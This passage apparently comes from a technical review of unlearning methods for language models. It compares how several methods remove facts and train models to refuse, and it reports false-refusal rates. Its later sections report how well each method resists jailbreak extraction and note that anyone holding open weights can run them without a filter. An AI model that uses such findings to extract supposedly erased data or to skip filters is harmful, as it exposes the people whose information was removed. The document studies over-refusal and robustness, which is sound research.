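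Averaging token probabilities over a whole answer can hide an increase in how often the model declines. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, and only the first token's probability drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.86. But the model will now begin nine out of ten replies differently, and after refusal training it will usually begin them with "I don't know".

Their remedy, answer preservation, compares the two replies directly:

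$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a retained question, $y$ is its correct answer and $y_{\text{idk}}$ is a refusal picked at random. The loss falls when the refusal becomes less likely relative to the answer. It looks like the preference version of refusal training with the roles reversed, but it needs no frozen copy of the model. The strength of its push on each question is

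$$w=\frac{1}{1+\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$, the push is only 0.01 when the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal, 0.5 when the two are equally likely, and 0.9 when the refusal is nine times as likely as the answer. Answer preservation therefore has little effect until the model starts to refuse a retained question.

In the clearest test, researchers chose 20 real people whom Llama 3 could answer questions about well and trained it to refuse those questions. They used another 20 people as retained examples and measured utility on 20 more who did not appear in the training. Ordinary refusal training reduced utility on those last 20 from 0.61 to zero, while training with answer preservation reduced it to 0.53. The forgetting score was 0.82 in both cases, so nearly all of the loss from ordinary training was avoidable.

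Answer preservation gave less protection on questions further from the training examples. On TriviaQA, a general quiz with short answers, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% with answer preservation and to 25% without it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the quiz's format resembles that of the forget set.

They also ran nine consecutive deletion requests on TOFU, each covering another tenth of the authors. By the end, utility was close to zero even with answer preservation. The model could still answer questions about the remaining authors, but it had lost much of its general knowledge. Adding unrelated examples to the shrinking retain set reduced the damage, which again suggests that the damage depended on what the retain examples covered.

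### Weakening the old answer as well

Answer preservation acts only on retained questions, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce leaks. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored it at 74.2 for utility but only 61.3 for forgetting on TOFU's 10% split. The forgetting score is probably low largely because it includes the probability of the true answer, which refusal training barely lowers.

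Their own method targets attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much information to take from each earlier token. The weights are

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $QK^{\top}$ contains a relevance score for each earlier token, $d$ is a fixed size and $\tau$ is a temperature, normally 1. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 4 and 0 after division by $\sqrt d$. At the normal temperature their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. At 2.3, a value the researchers used on TOFU, they are 0.85 and 0.15, so the model's attention is less selective.

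When the researchers raised the temperature, names and other factual words became much less likely, while grammatical words such as "is" and "the" changed less. They therefore made a frozen copy of the model with a raised temperature and trained the original to imitate it on the forget set. An ordinary retain loss protected the model's other knowledge. The resulting model writes coherent text without the forgotten facts, and the researchers can also add refusal training.

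| Method (TOFU, 10% split) | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Refusal training | 5.3 | 58.8 |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Attention smoothing, refusals and answer preservation | 75.6 | 86.9 |

The combination of erasing an answer and refusing the question had the best forgetting score and lowered utility by only 0.3 points, so the two did not interfere with each other on this benchmark.

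Facts about real people were harder to unlearn. Attention smoothing without refusals scored 55.8 for utility and 79.6 for forgetting, hardly better than the 52.8 and 78.0 for refusal training with answer preservation. It also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.5% to 68.8%, while the refusal-trained model scored 73.2%. Attention smoothing's large lead on TOFU may therefore depend on the model having learned TOFU's facts late and briefly.

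### Learning the boundary from near misses

*RULE* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A model that never refuses would have no good replies to learn from, so the method begins with a short round of ordinary refusal training. It then adds boundary questions, which are forget-set questions with the person changed. If the model must forget Stephen King, it learns where to stop refusing from the same question about J.K. Rowling.

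Each reply earns a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r=\begin{cases}\tfrac12[\text{refuses}]+\tfrac12[\text{names the subject}] & \text{for a forget-set question}\\[4pt]\tfrac12[\text{does not refuse}]+\tfrac12[\text{resembles the original answer}] & \text{for a boundary question}\end{cases}$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A good answer about Rowling scores 1, a wrong answer 0.5 and a refusal 0, so a false refusal lowers the score more than a wrong answer does.

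The other half of the formula is less convincing. A reply that names King and reveals the fact the model was meant to forget still earns 0.5. The highest-scoring reply is a refusal that names him, which tells any user whose information the developer removed. Au and colleagues worried about this kind of disclosure.

On RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, one version of RULE cut the overlap with true answers from 76.9 to 27.7 on questions about the forgotten person, and from 87.6 to 73.7 on neighbouring questions. Most of the drop on neighbouring questions came from the opening round of refusal training. After that round, the overlap was 77.4 on neighbouring questions and still 57.1 on questions about the forgotten person.

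The boundary questions were few but had a large effect. When the researchers replaced them with questions about another of the benchmark's targets, the score on neighbouring questions fell to 23.6. *RULE* reports no false-refusal rate for these tests, so the 14 points that the full method lost could come from refusals, wrong answers or both.

### Erasing and refusing as separate tasks

Two 2026 methods give erasing and refusing separate mechanisms. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, train the model to lose the forgotten material, then use a measure of its confidence to decide when to refuse. The measure, called energy, is

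$$E=-\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v}$$

where $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ as the next token. (The full formula also has a temperature, set to 1 here.) If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 10 and 0, the energy would be about −10. With scores of 2 and 0 it would be about −2.1. High energy means that no token has a high score, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has no answer ready.

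Training pushes the energy above one limit on the forget set and keeps it below another on the retain set. After training, the system averages the highest energies in each reply and replaces the reply with a refusal if the average is over a threshold.

Energy alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because subtracting the same number from every token's score would raise the energy without changing any token's probability. A model could in principle pass this test with its knowledge intact. But the paper's erasing score also includes the probability of paraphrased answers, which such a shift would not affect. On TOFU's 10% split, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the erasing score rose from 0.07 to 9.55, apparently on a ten-point scale, while the score for retained material fell from 7.46 to 7.43.

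General ability fell more in the WMDP tests. Biology accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 25.7%, about the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy also dropped, from 58.5% to 52.6%. Yang and colleagues still rank their method above RMU, which lowered MMLU accuracy to 49.4% in their tests. But RMU's developers reported 57.1% on the same model, so the comparison may depend on how each team tuned RMU.

The October paper by Chen and colleagues is more useful on false refusals because it reports their rate. With both suppression and refusal training, their Qwen3-VL model refused 1.16% of retained questions. Multiple-choice accuracy on retained questions was 62.3%, up from 59.8% before unlearning.

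Refusal training alone gave a false refusal rate of 0.53% but left much of the knowledge in place. Adding suppression raised that rate by only 0.63 percentage points. Without training on retained questions, the model refused all of them.

Like JensUn's count, the 1.16% comes from the same retain set as the training examples, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar questions.

### A filter in front of an unchanged model

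A developer can also screen questions without changing the model. *CURaTE* stores each deletion request as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts every user's question in the same way and compares it with the stored requests. If the similarity to any of them reaches a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the question goes to the model.

The filter learns from pairs of questions, using the loss

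$$\tfrac12\Big[s\,d^2+(1-s)\max(0,\,m-d)^2\Big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings, $m$ is a minimum distance, and $s$ is 1 for paraphrases and 0 for questions with different meanings. Paraphrases move together and different questions move apart. Many of the different pairs are near misses that share most of their wording, much like RULE's boundary questions.

On TOFU, the filter cut the overlap with forgotten answers from 0.509 to 0.043, while the score on retained answers fell only from 0.973 to 0.961. The score on general facts did not change. The drop was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, where the score on legitimate questions that resembled forgotten ones fell from 0.701 to 0.593.

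Across four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the questions it should have refused, and 90% of its refusals were correct. With random questions in place of the near misses, it caught 99.8%, but only 58% of its refusals were correct. So a filter also has a trade-off between catching more of these questions and refusing others wrongly, and a developer can shift it by changing the threshold. As with refusal training, the share of correct refusals would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

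Filters suit a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, because the company can screen every question and reply. It can also add a deletion request almost at once. CURaTE took 0.04 seconds to do this in one test, compared with about three minutes for refusal training.

As with EASE's correction, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Zare Zade and colleagues therefore rule out releasing such systems as open models. Someone with the weights of a Distinguishable Deletion model could ignore its threshold for refusing, but the model would still have gone through the erasing step.

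Privacy law may be a further obstacle, even if a company keeps the original model on its own servers. That model still contains the person's details, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues warn that keeping them could expose the company to legal claims.

### What happens under jailbreaks

The main experiments on answer preservation, attention smoothing and SUITE did not include jailbreaks. They show that a developer can avoid many false refusals, but the REBEL experiments showed that a good forgetting score does not establish resistance to extraction. The CURaTE paper tests paraphrases and acknowledges that it does not fully test jailbreaks.

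RULE was tested on RWKU's adversarial questions. The table shows the percentage overlap with true answers, so lower is better in every column except the last.

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Opening refusal training only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 77.4 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
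| RULE | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |

RULE beat NPO by about 20 points on the first two kinds of question but did slightly worse on the adversarial ones. The boundary it learned evidently fits plain questions better than disguised ones. The latent adversarial version of NPO scored 12.0 on the adversarial questions, but only 63.3 on neighbouring ones. The old trade-off remains between those two methods, since the one that leaks 26 points less also scores about ten points lower on legitimate questions.

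Yang and colleagues compared their method with four that leave the weights unchanged. They measured how often each method recognised a question from TOFU's 10% forget set, with and without a jailbreak.

| Method | Recognised without a jailbreak | Recognised with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Filter combined with prompting | 94.3% | 94.3% |
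| Guardrail | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 100% | 100% |

Screening the questions worked far better than asking the model to regulate its own answers. But the perfect score in the last row covers only questions that the system should refuse, and a threshold low enough to refuse everything would also produce it. The system probably doesn't refuse everything, since its score on retained material barely changed, but a count of false refusals at the same threshold would show for certain.

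Only the October paper reports both a jailbreak test and a false-refusal rate. Its model answered 5.0% of forgotten multiple-choice questions correctly when asked normally and 2.5% under a jailbreak, with similar results for paraphrases and two other kinds of altered prompt. Overlap in open answers stayed below 0.08. Together with the false-refusal rate of 1.16%, these results are the best published evidence among these methods that a model can resist extraction without refusing often.

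The same paper also reports a less encouraging result that involves no jailbreak. On the benchmark's held-out test set, where lower scores also mean better forgetting, overlap in open answers fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. The model was evidently still trying to answer many of these questions, since declining them would have brought the score close to zero, as it did on the forget set. Multiple-choice accuracy on the test set fell from 60.8% to 40.0%, still well above guessing. The false-refusal rate may therefore be low partly because the model refuses mainly questions close to those it was trained on, which would also lead it to reveal material it was meant to forget when the questions change.
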